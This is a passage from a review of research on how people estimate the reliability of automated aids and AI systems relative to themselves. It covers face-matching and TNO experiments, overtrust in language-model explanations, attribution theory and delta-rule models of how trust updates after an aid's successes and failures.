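These participants underrated themselves by more than they underrated the system. They overestimated the system's lead over them by 11 points, putting it at 23.8 points when it was 12.8. TNO's participants had slightly underestimated the aid's lead. Participants who believed the system was so far ahead should have accepted nearly all its answers. Accepting every answer would have given them a score of 95%, but they averaged 91.3%. As at TNO, participants followed the aid less than their own estimates warranted.

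Almost four in five participants predicted that they would score below 95% with the system's help, although they could have scored 95% by agreeing with it every time. The experimenters suggest that participants may have been aware that they would overrule correct answers. It is also possible that participants did not realise that always agreeing would score 95%.

Participants who rated the system further above themselves tended to gain more from it, with a correlation of .27 between the perceived gap and the gain. The experimenters measured gain as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 36 to 38 correct answers out of 40 counted the same as going from 26 to 33. In an earlier experiment, with 101 people and a system that was 97.6% accurate, the correlation between the perceived gap and the simple rise in accuracy was .23. Those participants gave their estimates at the end, when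 they knew how using the system had felt, whereas participants in the main experiment gave theirs first.

Most of the link appears to come from beliefs about the system. Estimates of the system's accuracy correlated with the gain at .25, while estimates of one's own accuracy correlated with it at −.11, which could be chance. These relationships are weak, and the experiment did not change people's beliefs to test the effect. They also come from a system that was better than most of its users, so almost any additional agreement with it would raise a user's score. Even with this system, people who said they trusted it did worse on the two pairs it got wrong, giving the correct answer 1.06 times on average, against 1.33 times for those who did not trust it.

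### Answers that come with explanations

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and people who judge such answers tend to rate them too high. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' original explanations and overestimated the models' accuracy.

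In the second experiment, 179 people judged explanations of different lengths, which opened with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Because the experimenters controlled the length, this is good evidence that the text itself raises trust. When the opening words matched the probability that the model had internally assigned to its answer, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

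This probability is the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between it and the reader's confidence the "calibration gap". This gap is not the same as calibration error, because the model's confidence can also be wrong. UC Irvine's announcement of the published study (2025) reports both the gap and the simpler finding that people generally overestimate the accuracy of the models' output.

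There are two reasons not to conclude that people overrate language models in general. First, participants gave item confidence, the measure on which people also tend to overrate themselves. Second, the questions were hard for the models. Steyvers and colleagues chose them so that the models' confidence would range fairly evenly from low to high, which meant including many more low-confidence questions than a random sample would. On the selected questions, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. A person with a realistic view of a model's accuracy on ordinary questions would overrate it on these. Gigerenzer and colleagues criticize studies of people's overconfidence in their own knowledge for the same reason.

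The models are also old now. If newer models answer more of the same questions correctly, readers who trust them just as much will overestimate them by less. The effect of length is less likely to depend on the model's accuracy, since it appeared when accuracy stayed the same.

### Judging one's own work after an AI has helped

People can also overrate what they achieve with an AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used an AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison norm for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points, according to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). If a point is one problem, they overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points.

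In studies of unaided work, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern was much weaker or absent among people who used the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that this is because AI weakens the usual link between the quality of an answer and the ability of the person who wrote it. A beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so people at any level will misjudge their ability if they base their judgment on what they produced.

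WBUR (2026) reports that participants with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident about their performance and less accurate in judging it. This is a correlation, so it does not show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves. People who are comfortable with technology may overrate both their AI skills and their test results.

A score achieved with an AI's help reflects both the person's reliability and the AI's. Someone who overrates it may think too highly of the AI or of her own ability to catch its mistakes, and we can't tell which from a single figure. The self-estimates of the TNO group that saw the aid's answer first are ambiguous in the same way. People also don't always overrate aided work. The face-matching participants predicted that they would score 81.5% with the system's help, and they scored 91.3%. However, they were predicting a score rather than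 judging one they had already achieved, and the system showed them only "same" or "different", not an impressive piece of work.

Help can also change what people think they could do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, then did worse in an exam without it and did not recognize the decline. The face-matching study contains a milder sign of the same thing. After working with the system, participants estimated that they would have scored 69.1% on those pairs without it, up from 64.2% after working alone. They had received no feedback to justify the higher figure. The rise moved a low estimate closer to the truth, but a similar rise would make an overestimate less accurate. The experimenters note that the system may not have caused the rise, because it brought estimates back towards the 71.9% participants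 had given before they began.

### Why the errors about aids differ

People could underrate older automation and overrate language models even if they trusted both equally. For example, someone who assumes that any aid is right 75% of the time will underrate the facial recognition system, which is right 95% of the time, by 20 points. She will also overrate GPT-3.5 by 20 points on the questions that Steyvers and colleagues chose, where it is right 55% of the time. To compare attitudes fairly, experimenters would have to give people a simple aid and a language model with the same true reliability and ask about both in the same way.

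Such an assumption can't explain the TNO results. That aid was right 70% of the time, so someone who assumed 75% would have overrated it, but participants underrated it. Unlike the readers of the language models' answers, they got feedback that let them see every mistake. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of those readers to know too little about the subjects to answer without help, so the readers could seldom recognize a wrong answer and trust the models less because of it.

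People can notice an aid's mistakes without feedback by comparing its answers with their own, but they will also count some of its correct answers as mistakes. When participants in the face-matching task disagreed with the system about a pair of photographs, the system was right more often than they were. People who judge an aid by their own answers will therefore underrate one that is more accurate than they are. This can't explain the face-matching estimates, because participants gave them before the system had helped them with any pair, but it could keep people's opinion of an aid low during months of use without feedback.

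Explanations have the opposite effect. The TNO software and the facial recognition system gave only an answer, with no reasoning to persuade users. A language model also gives arguments for its answer, and Brenner and colleagues think that confidence in a single case depends mainly on the balance of arguments for and against. On that view, a reader who sees several sentences in favour and none against is likely to feel sure, even if she knows that such models are often wrong. She might therefore trust each answer too much and still give a sensible estimate of how many out of 50 are right. Steyvers and colleagues' results concern single answers, so they don't rule this out.

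The table gives true reliability first and perceived reliability after the arrow. Estimates are overall estimates unless the entry says "per answer".

| Study | Task | Oneself | The aid | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, as reported by Brenner and colleagues | Psychology questions | 72% → 81% per answer, 63% overall | – | – |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | General knowledge | 52.9% → 66.7% per answer, about 51% overall | – | None |
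| Gigerenzer and colleagues | City sizes | 71.7% → 70.8% per answer, about 53% overall | – | None |
| Van Maanen and colleagues | Predicting the next number | about 52.5% → 48.5% | about 70% → 63% | On every trial |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, as reported by Zhang and colleagues | Simulated warehouse | – | 75% → too low after hearing 60% or 75%, more accurate after hearing 90% | – |
| *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* | Matching faces | 82.2% → 71.9% before starting, 64.2% after 40 pairs | 95% → 88.0% | On three examples only |
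| Steyvers and colleagues | Judging language models' answers | – | 50% to 63% → too high, per answer | Explanations only |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Logic problems with an AI's help | Aided score about 4 points too high on 20 problems | – | – |

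## Why might people judge the aid's errors more harshly than their own?

The TNO participants underrated the aid by 7 percentage points and themselves by 4. Because the aid made fewer mistakes, the difference in how harshly they judged each mistake may be larger than those figures suggest. Suppose a person tallies successes and errors but counts every error as more than one. She would have to count each of the aid's errors about 1.37 times to turn its true 70% into a perceived 63%, but each of her own only about 1.17 times to turn her 52.5% into 48.5%. If she had given the aid's errors the same weight as her own, she would have rated it at nearly 67%. The averages are too noisy to establish that the weights differ, but an explanation of the harsher treatment has to account for a difference of roughly this size.

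People can be harsh on an aid by rating it low or by being reluctant to follow its answers, and the TNO participants showed signs of both. Explanations based on blame and on expectations apply mainly to the low rating, while an explanation based on the reasons people can see for an answer applies mainly to the reluctance.

### Excuses for oneself but not for the aid

When people can't see why someone failed, they infer a cause. Psychologists call the inferred cause an *attribution*. Bernard Weiner's attribution theory sorts causes by whether they lie inside the agent (like a lack of skill) or outside (like a hard task), whether they are temporary or lasting, and whether the agent could have controlled them. People expect a failure to happen again if they blame a lasting cause, and they are less inclined to forgive it if they think the agent could have controlled the cause.

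People tend to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances, which is called the correspondence bias. The TNO researchers extended this idea to automated aids. Suppose a radar operator and her software both misidentify a ship in heavy rain. She knows the picture was hard to read, but she doesn't know that the software received a damaged signal. She therefore blames her own error on the rain and the software's error on a defect. Since the rain will pass but a defect would remain, she expects to do better tomorrow but sees no reason why the software should. She would reason the same way about a human colleague whose screen she couldn't see.

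The blame ratings at TNO partly fit this account, but attributions concern what will happen next, whereas the TNO participants estimated the percentage of correct answers in a block they had just finished. An excuse for an error doesn't change that percentage. Blame can lower an estimate of the past only if it affects how people reconstruct the total. For example, a student may leave out the errors she considers bad luck, and so report how good she thinks she is instead of how often she was right. This is plausible, since few people can keep two exact tallies over 100 trials, but the experiment did not test it.

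Excuses also can't explain why the participants underrated themselves after the first block. If they had discounted their own errors, they should have rated themselves too high. At best, excuses explain why they underrated the aid by more. Even that explanation would fail if people who knew exactly what had limited an aid still judged its errors more harshly than their own.

### A machine that should not make mistakes

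The *perfect automation schema* also leads to a low estimate, but in a different way. A schema is a set of expectations that guides what a person notices and remembers. People know that they make mistakes, so another one doesn't surprise them. But if they expect a machine to be almost perfect, they notice and remember each of its mistakes. Errors then make up too large a share of what they recall, and they trust the machine less than its record justifies.

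In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had Cameron University students look at slides of terrain and decide, with an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err.

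The schema would produce both the high initial trust and the later distrust. The effect of the explanation is more ambiguous, because it fits attribution theory just as well. An explanation prepares users for errors, which should weaken the schema, but it also gives them an excuse for the aid, which they otherwise lack according to attribution theory. Giving users only an error rate would separate the two accounts, since it prepares them for errors without excusing the aid. The TNO participants had read such a rate and still underrated the software. This counts against the schema as the main cause of their under-trust, but not decisively, because TNO had no group that went without the warning, and such a group might have rated the aid even lower.

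Surprise at the aid's errors should also wear off with experience. By the time of their first estimate, the TNO participants had probably seen the aid fail about 40 times, and after another 100 trials they still underrated it by as much. The schema could still explain this if the first few errors fixed a low opinion that later trials did not change. In that case, ratings should start high and drop sharply during practice, but the TNO study did not collect ratings that early.

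Because the schema concerns machines, the most direct test is to compare a machine with a human adviser who makes the same errors. In earlier experiments with nearly 275 Cameron University students, participants said they favoured automated aids over human ones but were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The researchers assumed a perfect automation schema to explain this discrepancy, but had not yet measured it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a related pattern, algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err even though it outperforms the human alternative. They cite a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

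More recent experiments found no such leniency towards people. More than 800 participants made loan decisions, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-rays, or judged containers in a simulated chemical plant. They received recommendations described as coming from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system, and half of the participants encountered an obvious error. In all three tasks, participants trusted the human more than either machine. In the loan and X-ray tasks, an error reduced trust in the machines no more than it reduced trust in the human. Participants estimated the reliability of the X-ray recommendations at 77% on average, when it was 90% or 100%. That average includes recommendations attributed to the human expert, so people can underrate advice even when they think it comes from a person.

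The experimenters point out that their human adviser was an expert, unlike the human partners in earlier studies. Whether people forgive a human more readily than a machine may depend on which human they have in mind. A third estimate, of a human partner who was right 70% of the time, would have helped explain the TNO result. If participants had underrated the partner as much as the software, the explanation would have to be that people judge themselves and others differently, as attribution theory proposes, and not their beliefs about machines.

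### Errors on easy cases

In two experiments on target detection, researchers varied whether an aid failed on easy trials or only on difficult ones, and errors on the easy trials reduced trust most. Attribution theory offers an explanation. A user who overlooks a well-hidden target can blame the camouflage, and can excuse an aid for the same reason. When the aid misses a target in plain view, the user has to look for a fault in the aid.

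She may then conclude that the fault affects everything the aid does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), a study of people's beliefs about themselves, others and AI agents, found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who thinks this way will take a failure on an easy case as a sign that the aid is even worse on hard ones. The same study found that people tend to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves, so they can keep believing that machines are good at most things despite some experience of their weaknesses.

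A simpler possible explanation is that, where nobody reveals the correct answers, users notice more of the errors on easy cases because they can check those themselves. But the visibility of errors can't fully explain the harsher judgments. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

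Anthis and colleagues then tested whether errors on easy tasks also reduce reliance on a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Everyone saw every failure and then a summary of the results, so failures on simple diagrams were no more visible than failures on complex ones.

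Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The kind of error made little difference. Participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = .161). Errors on simple diagrams did lower scores on a questionnaire about how useful AI is more than errors on complex ones (*p* = .036). That result is fragile because it comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold.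 The questionnaire also asked about AI in general, such as whether it increases one's productivity, rather than how often this tool was right.

The bids may not be sensitive enough to reveal a small effect. If participants had expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. The average bid dropped by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. Participants had good reason to bid less than these values because they had to write their own prompts, but the small drop suggests that bids respond weakly even to large differences in reliability. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 5 cents or more, and the effect of easy errors may well be smaller.

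Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that reliance depends both on how well people expect a tool to perform and on how clearly they see where it fails. They had presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of failures easy to spot. A participant who realizes that the tool fails only on simple diagrams can stop trusting it with those and still use it for the rest. An error on an easy case may damage trust most when the user can't tell what kind of case the tool gets wrong.

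### Seeing the reasons for only one of the answers

Even if the TNO participants rated the aid unfairly, they still rated it well above themselves. Blame and disappointed expectations therefore cannot explain why they followed it so little.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume an error in either rating. People know the reasons for their own opinion but not for an adviser's. If they weight each opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will favour their own even when the adviser's grounds are just as good. In the TNO task, a student might remember that her last three predictions had fitted a pattern, but see only a lit button for the aid's answer. She could then rate the aid as more reliable overall and still be more confident in her own answer on a particular item.

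Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how strongly people favour themselves. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own first estimate and the estimate of another student, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. They received no feedback, but each final answer with a smaller error than average earned a bonus. Yaniv calculated

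weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. For example, a student who first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, is given 1830 as advice and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years between her estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.27. That was also the average weight in the study, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisers were fellow students, so on average the students had no good reason to treat their own estimates as better.

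If this explanation is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more evidence for their own view. Yaniv found that they do, but this is weak support, because someone who knows more than her adviser ought to give the advice less weight whether or not she can see the adviser's reasons. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) mention that people gave other opinions about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight of them. Access to reasons would explain this too, since extra answers without reasons give a person no more arguments to weigh. But this behavior is harder to justify, because agreement among eight people is itself a reason to believe them.

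Most of this evidence concerns human advice. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) examined 143 studies and found that a typical laboratory experiment asks people for a number and then shows them an anonymous peer's opinion. By contrast, people usually use the same aid many times and can learn how good it is. Still, people also favor their own view over advice that doesn't come from a person. Yaniv cites a study by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts more weight than statistical ones.

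If access to reasons matters, people should follow an aid more when they see its answer before they have built a case for their own. The TNO comparison found no such difference overall, but it could measure only how often people's answers matched the aid's, so it is mild evidence against this explanation. A better test would show some users the aid's reasons and others only its answer, keeping the aid's accuracy the same. If both groups rejected its advice equally often, hidden reasons could not be the cause. The reasons shown would have to be no more persuasive than the aid's accuracy justifies, because language models' explanations can lead readers to trust the answers too much.

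Yaniv and Kleinberger distinguish an adviser's reputation from people's tendency to discount advice. They found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This imbalance could lower people's estimates of an aid's reliability, but it could also apply to human advisers.

### Does blame lower the estimate or only accompany it?

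The TNO participants rated the causes of errors and reliability in the same sitting. A participant who already thought poorly of the aid may have called its errors lasting and avoidable because that fit her opinion. Dzindolet and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, because they controlled whether students received an explanation. But the explanation changed both what the students expected and whom or what they could blame.

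An experiment could separate these effects by assigning the causes at random. Everyone would do the TNO task with an aid that gave the same 70 right answers and the same 30 wrong ones, after reading that it was right about 70% of the time. After each of the aid's errors, one group would learn that the aid had received a damaged number, another that its program contained a faulty rule, and a control group only that the answer was wrong. Either a damaged number or a faulty rule could produce the same wrong answers, so the experimenters would not have to deceive anyone. After the block, participants would estimate the percentage of answers the aid had got right, predict the percentage for the next block, and rate the causes of its errors.

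If the participants who read about damaged numbers gave the aid a higher estimate for the past block than those who read about the faulty rule, blame would be lowering the estimate, because the aid's record was the same for both groups. If the groups differed only in their predictions, blame would be affecting what people expect of the aid but not how they judge its past performance. If they named different causes but gave the same estimates and predictions, the harsher attributions at TNO probably accompanied the low rating without causing it. To test the perfect automation schema as well, the experimenters could tell half of each group that the answers came from a person.

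Such an experiment would need many more people than TNO had. Individual ratings of the aid in the TNO study had a standard deviation of 14 points, so an experimenter would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points.

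## Does repetition by itself correct the estimates?

The TNO participants underrated their aid by about 7 points after 140 trials and about 8 after 240. They may have been learning slowly, in which case a few hundred more trials would have corrected their estimate. Or they may have lowered their estimate too much after each of the aid's errors, in which case it would have stayed low however many trials they did. To find out which, we have to look at how a single trial changes an estimate.

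### Learning from one case at a time

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the *delta rule*. A person has an estimate, sees whether an answer was right, and moves her estimate part of the way towards what she saw:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the answer was right and 0% if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the *learning rate* is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. Suppose someone thinks her aid is right 60% of the time, and her learning rate is 0.05. If the aid's next answer is right, the prediction error is +40 points and her estimate rises by 2 points, to 62%. If it is wrong, the prediction error is −60 points and her estimate falls by 3 points, to 57%. Her estimate of her own reliability can follow the same rule if she finds out whether her answers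 were right.

*Illustration with one learning rate.* An aid is right 80% of the time. Its user starts with an estimate of 50% and has a learning rate of 0.05. Since the outcome averages 80%, each case closes on average 5% of the remaining distance to 80%. After *n* cases, her expected estimate in per cent is

80 − 30 × 0.95ⁿ

which is about 76% after 40 cases and nearly 80% after 100. Her actual estimate never settles completely, because every new case shifts it. After long practice it would typically be about 6 points off at any given moment, but as often too high as too low, so the average over many such people would be right.

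*Illustration with two learning rates.* The aid is the same, but the user now has a learning rate of 0.05 after a success and 0.10 after a failure. Call her estimate *r*, written as a fraction. Successes come with a probability of 0.8, and each moves her up by 0.05 × (1 − *r*). Failures come with a probability of 0.2, and each moves her down by 0.10 × *r*. Her estimate stops drifting when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

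0.8 × 0.05 × (1 − *r*) = 0.2 × 0.10 × *r*

This simplifies to 0.04 = 0.06*r*, so *r* is about 0.67. At 67%, four successes raise her estimate by about 1.7 points each, and the one failure in five cancels those gains. Her estimate stays about 13 points too low however long she practises, and it would settle at the same value if she had started at 100%.

For an aid that is right a share *p* of the time, and a user whose learning rate is *k* times as high after failures as after successes, the same steps give

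resting point = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

A person who keeps a tally and counts each error *k* times arrives at the same figure. The weight of 1.37 that turns the TNO aid's true 70% into a perceived 63% would therefore also keep a learner's estimate at 63% permanently.

The table adds a learner who treats successes and failures alike but learns five times more slowly. All three learners start with an estimate of 50%, and the aid is right 80% of the time.

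| Cases seen | One rate of 0.05 | One rate of 0.01 | 0.05 after successes, 0.10 after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | 69% | 67% |
| 400 | 80% | 79% | 67% |

After 100 cases, the estimates of the slow learner and the biased learner are only 2 points apart, so an experimenter who asked only then could hardly distinguish them. After 400 cases, the slow learner is almost exactly right, while the biased learner's estimate has not changed. An experimenter needs a series of estimates, or much longer practice, to tell which kind of learner a person is.

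TNO collected two estimates. If its participants had been fair but slow learners, with a learning rate of 0.01, the second 100 trials should have closed 63% of the gap and left an error of less than 3 points. The actual error was 8 points, with a standard error of about 2. Slow learning also doesn't easily explain how the gap arose. Participants had read, correctly, that the software was right about 70% of the time, so a fair learner who believed this would have started at the correct figure and on average stayed there. Either the participants did not believe it or the aid's failures lowered their estimates.

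Their errors in estimating their own reliability, −5 points and then −3, are consistent with slow learning at a rate of about 0.005. Given standard errors of about 2 points, they are equally consistent with a constant error of −4 points. Two constant biases, a larger one about the aid and a smaller one about oneself, can explain all four averages. If so, practice corrected neither estimate.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

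*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment that tracked people's trust in an automated aid from case to case. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and picked the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. The screen showed whether that choice was right, so they could work out whether the aid had been right. They ended each trial by marking their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the experimenters converted to a score from 0 to 100.

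The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was right. The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of trial. It omits two kinds that almost never occurred, in which the aid agreed with participants' first choice but they then switched.

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
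| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell much more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded. When participants chose correctly both times, their trust fell by 3.7 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 after a right one. When they were wrong both times, it fell by 4.2 and rose by 1.6. Both differences were significant (*p* < .001). Earlier experiments had found the same pattern after one or two failures among many successes, and it also held in this experiment, where the aid failed in 12 of 40 trials.

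Larger steps after failures do not require a higher learning rate for failures, like the one in the second illustration. Under the delta rule, someone whose trust stands at 75 is 75 points away from a failure and only 25 points away from a success, so with a single learning rate her trust falls three times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. The observed drops were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises. Trust after the last trial averaged about 71 across the three groups, which by the same arithmetic predicts a ratio of about 2.4. Most of the difference between failures and successes could therefore arise because people already trusted the aid a good deal.

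The comparison is rough because it treats a trust rating as a percentage and uses the final average for all 40 trials. Still, even an unbiased learner using a fairly reliable aid would show the common pattern of gaining trust slowly and losing it quickly. Such an aid succeeds so often that trust would climb to the top of the scale if each success raised it as much as each failure lowered it. To show that people give failures too much weight, an experimenter would have to estimate separate learning rates for successes and failures, or show that people's estimates settle below the aid's actual reliability.

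The final ratings don't show whether repetition corrects the estimates either. Trust after the 40th trial averaged 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. These averages are all below the aids' true reliabilities, but the gaps are not calibration errors because trust ratings have no true value. The ratings do show good resolution on average, since trust rose by 25 points as reliability rose by 20.

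The aid's errors also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. When her first choice was correct, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if she followed it and by 3.7 if she did not (*p* = .01). The paper attributes this to *outcome bias*, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. The aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so someone interested only in its reliability should have reacted equally to both. Another possible explanation is that people are more likely to follow an aid when they trust it more, and their trust then has further to fall.

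A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong than when it had been right (1.9 against 1.2 points, *p* < .001). A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the first choice had been right than when it had been wrong (5.0 against 4.2 points, *p* = .07). The paper calls this a contrast effect. Surprise could also explain it. When the aid confirms an answer that a person was already sure of, she expects it to be right and learns little from finding out that it was.

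Whatever the cause, a person's own success affects how much credit she gives the aid. This could be one explanation for the uneven pattern at TNO. If the participants got better at the number task, more of the aid's correct answers would have matched answers they had already found, and more of its errors would have come on trials they got right. Both changes would hold down their opinion of the aid while their opinion of themselves rose. However, the effects in the picture experiment are small, and the TNO participants improved only a little.

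### Asking for a percentage after every case

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022), Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues asked students at the University of Western Australia to estimate an aid's reliability, so the estimates can be compared with its actual reliability. The students used a set of rules to sort ships on a map display into six types. For each ship, they chose a type and stated how likely their choice was to be correct. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the correct type, their decision and the aid's recommendation together, so unlike the TNO participants, they did not have to compare rows of buttons to see whether they or the aid had been right. On the same screen, they used a slider to give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the aid would be right about the next ship.

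The paper reports two experiments, and the same group ran a companion experiment with the same task. None of the students knew when the aid's reliability would change.

| Experiment | Ships | True reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Companion experiment | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75% |
| First experiment | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting with either |
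| Second experiment | 160 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The aid's latest answer had a large effect on the next estimate, which fell after an error and rose after a correct answer. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had seen the aid perform poorly gave it lower estimates later, when it was performing well. Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own classification, but the link between perceived reliability and acceptance was weaker after a phase of low reliability.

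Researchers later fitted eight models of learning to the estimates of 240 students from the three experiments, after excluding 20 who did not seem to be taking the slider seriously. They compared the models with a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. One model gave every past case equal weight. It fitted poorly because, after 100 cases, one more could hardly change its estimate, whereas the latest answer had a strong effect on the students' estimates. The ordinary delta rule fitted better, but a learning rate high enough to match the jumps after single answers made the aid's longer record lose its influence too quickly.

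The most successful model solved this by combining two delta rules, one that updates a person's estimate slowly and another that updates it fast. In this model, she normally reports the slow estimate, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that the aid has changed and reports the fast one. The model had the best score in seven of the eight conditions and the second-best in the other.

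For students who started with the 60% aid, the average fitted learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.38 for the fast one, and the threshold was 35 points. If a student's estimates are both 75% and the aid makes an error, her slow estimate falls to 73% and her fast one to 47%. The 26-point difference is below the threshold, so she answers with the slow estimate, 73%. If the aid errs again, the slow estimate falls to 71% and the fast one to 29%. The difference is now 42 points, which is above the threshold, so she answers 29%. If the aid is then correct, the fast estimate rises to 56%, the difference falls below the threshold, and she answers 71%.

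With an aid this reliable, only failures can trigger such a jump. While the slow estimate is above 65%, successes cannot put the fast estimate 35 points ahead, because no estimate can exceed 100%. So although the model treats successes and failures alike, for a fairly reliable aid it produces sudden drops without matching rises, which makes the average answer slightly lower than the truth. Some under-trust could therefore come from watching for changes in the aid's reliability, even if people don't judge single errors more harshly. This would matter less for the TNO estimates, because participants there judged a whole block of 100 trials instead of the next case.

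The slow learning rates, which averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, could explain why students' estimates of the aid stay low after a bad phase ends. For the students whose aid dropped from 90% to 50%, the average fitted starting estimate was 80%, with a slow rate of 0.02. If we ignore the fast estimate, a student with these values would reach 86% in the first phase and fall to 66% in the second. After the aid returned to 90%, she would be at 79% after 40 ships and 85% after 80. She would seem to hold the bad phase against the aid for a long time, but she would be updating fairly and would eventually catch up.

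The fit of this model is therefore not evidence of a permanent bias. It is not evidence against one either, because none of the eight models had a separate learning rate for failures. The researchers did check whether people systematically distort the probabilities they report, and the combined delta rule still performed best. But the bias in the second illustration is an extra penalty for each error, not a distortion in how people report an estimate.

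In the experiment with the temporary drop, students had heard that the aid's past performance indicated a reliability of 90%, but the average fitted starting estimates were between 77% and 84%. Like the participants in the face-matching study, many seem to have discounted the figure before they had seen the aid make a mistake. The slider, which returned to 50% before every judgment, may also have pulled their answers towards the middle.

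### People who do not update

The averages don't show how much people differed. Most students (83%) had one model that clearly fit them best. Among these students, one of the two delta-rule models fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. Another 9% to 37% were best described by a model in which a person keeps her estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then changes it in one step. For 7% to 47%, the best-fitting model was one with no learning at all.

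If some people learn and others don't, their average can look like that of a single biased learner. Suppose two thirds of the participants become exactly right about the aid, while the other third never revise an estimate that is 21 points too low. The average error then settles at −7 points, as it did at TNO, although nobody gives failures extra weight. More practice would help neither group. Testing this explanation would require following each person's estimates instead of the average.

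Not updating can also be sensible when the change is small. Students who matched the no-learning model were especially common where the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%. In ten cases, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes three or more errors about 7% of the time by chance, and an aid that is right 70% of the time makes fewer than three about 38% of the time. Ten cases are therefore weak evidence of such a drop, and a person needs either more cases or a bigger drop to detect it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* measures people's ability to notice a decline by the loss of reliability at which they have a 50% chance of reporting a failure within a given monitoring time.

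### When neither trust nor self-confidence moves

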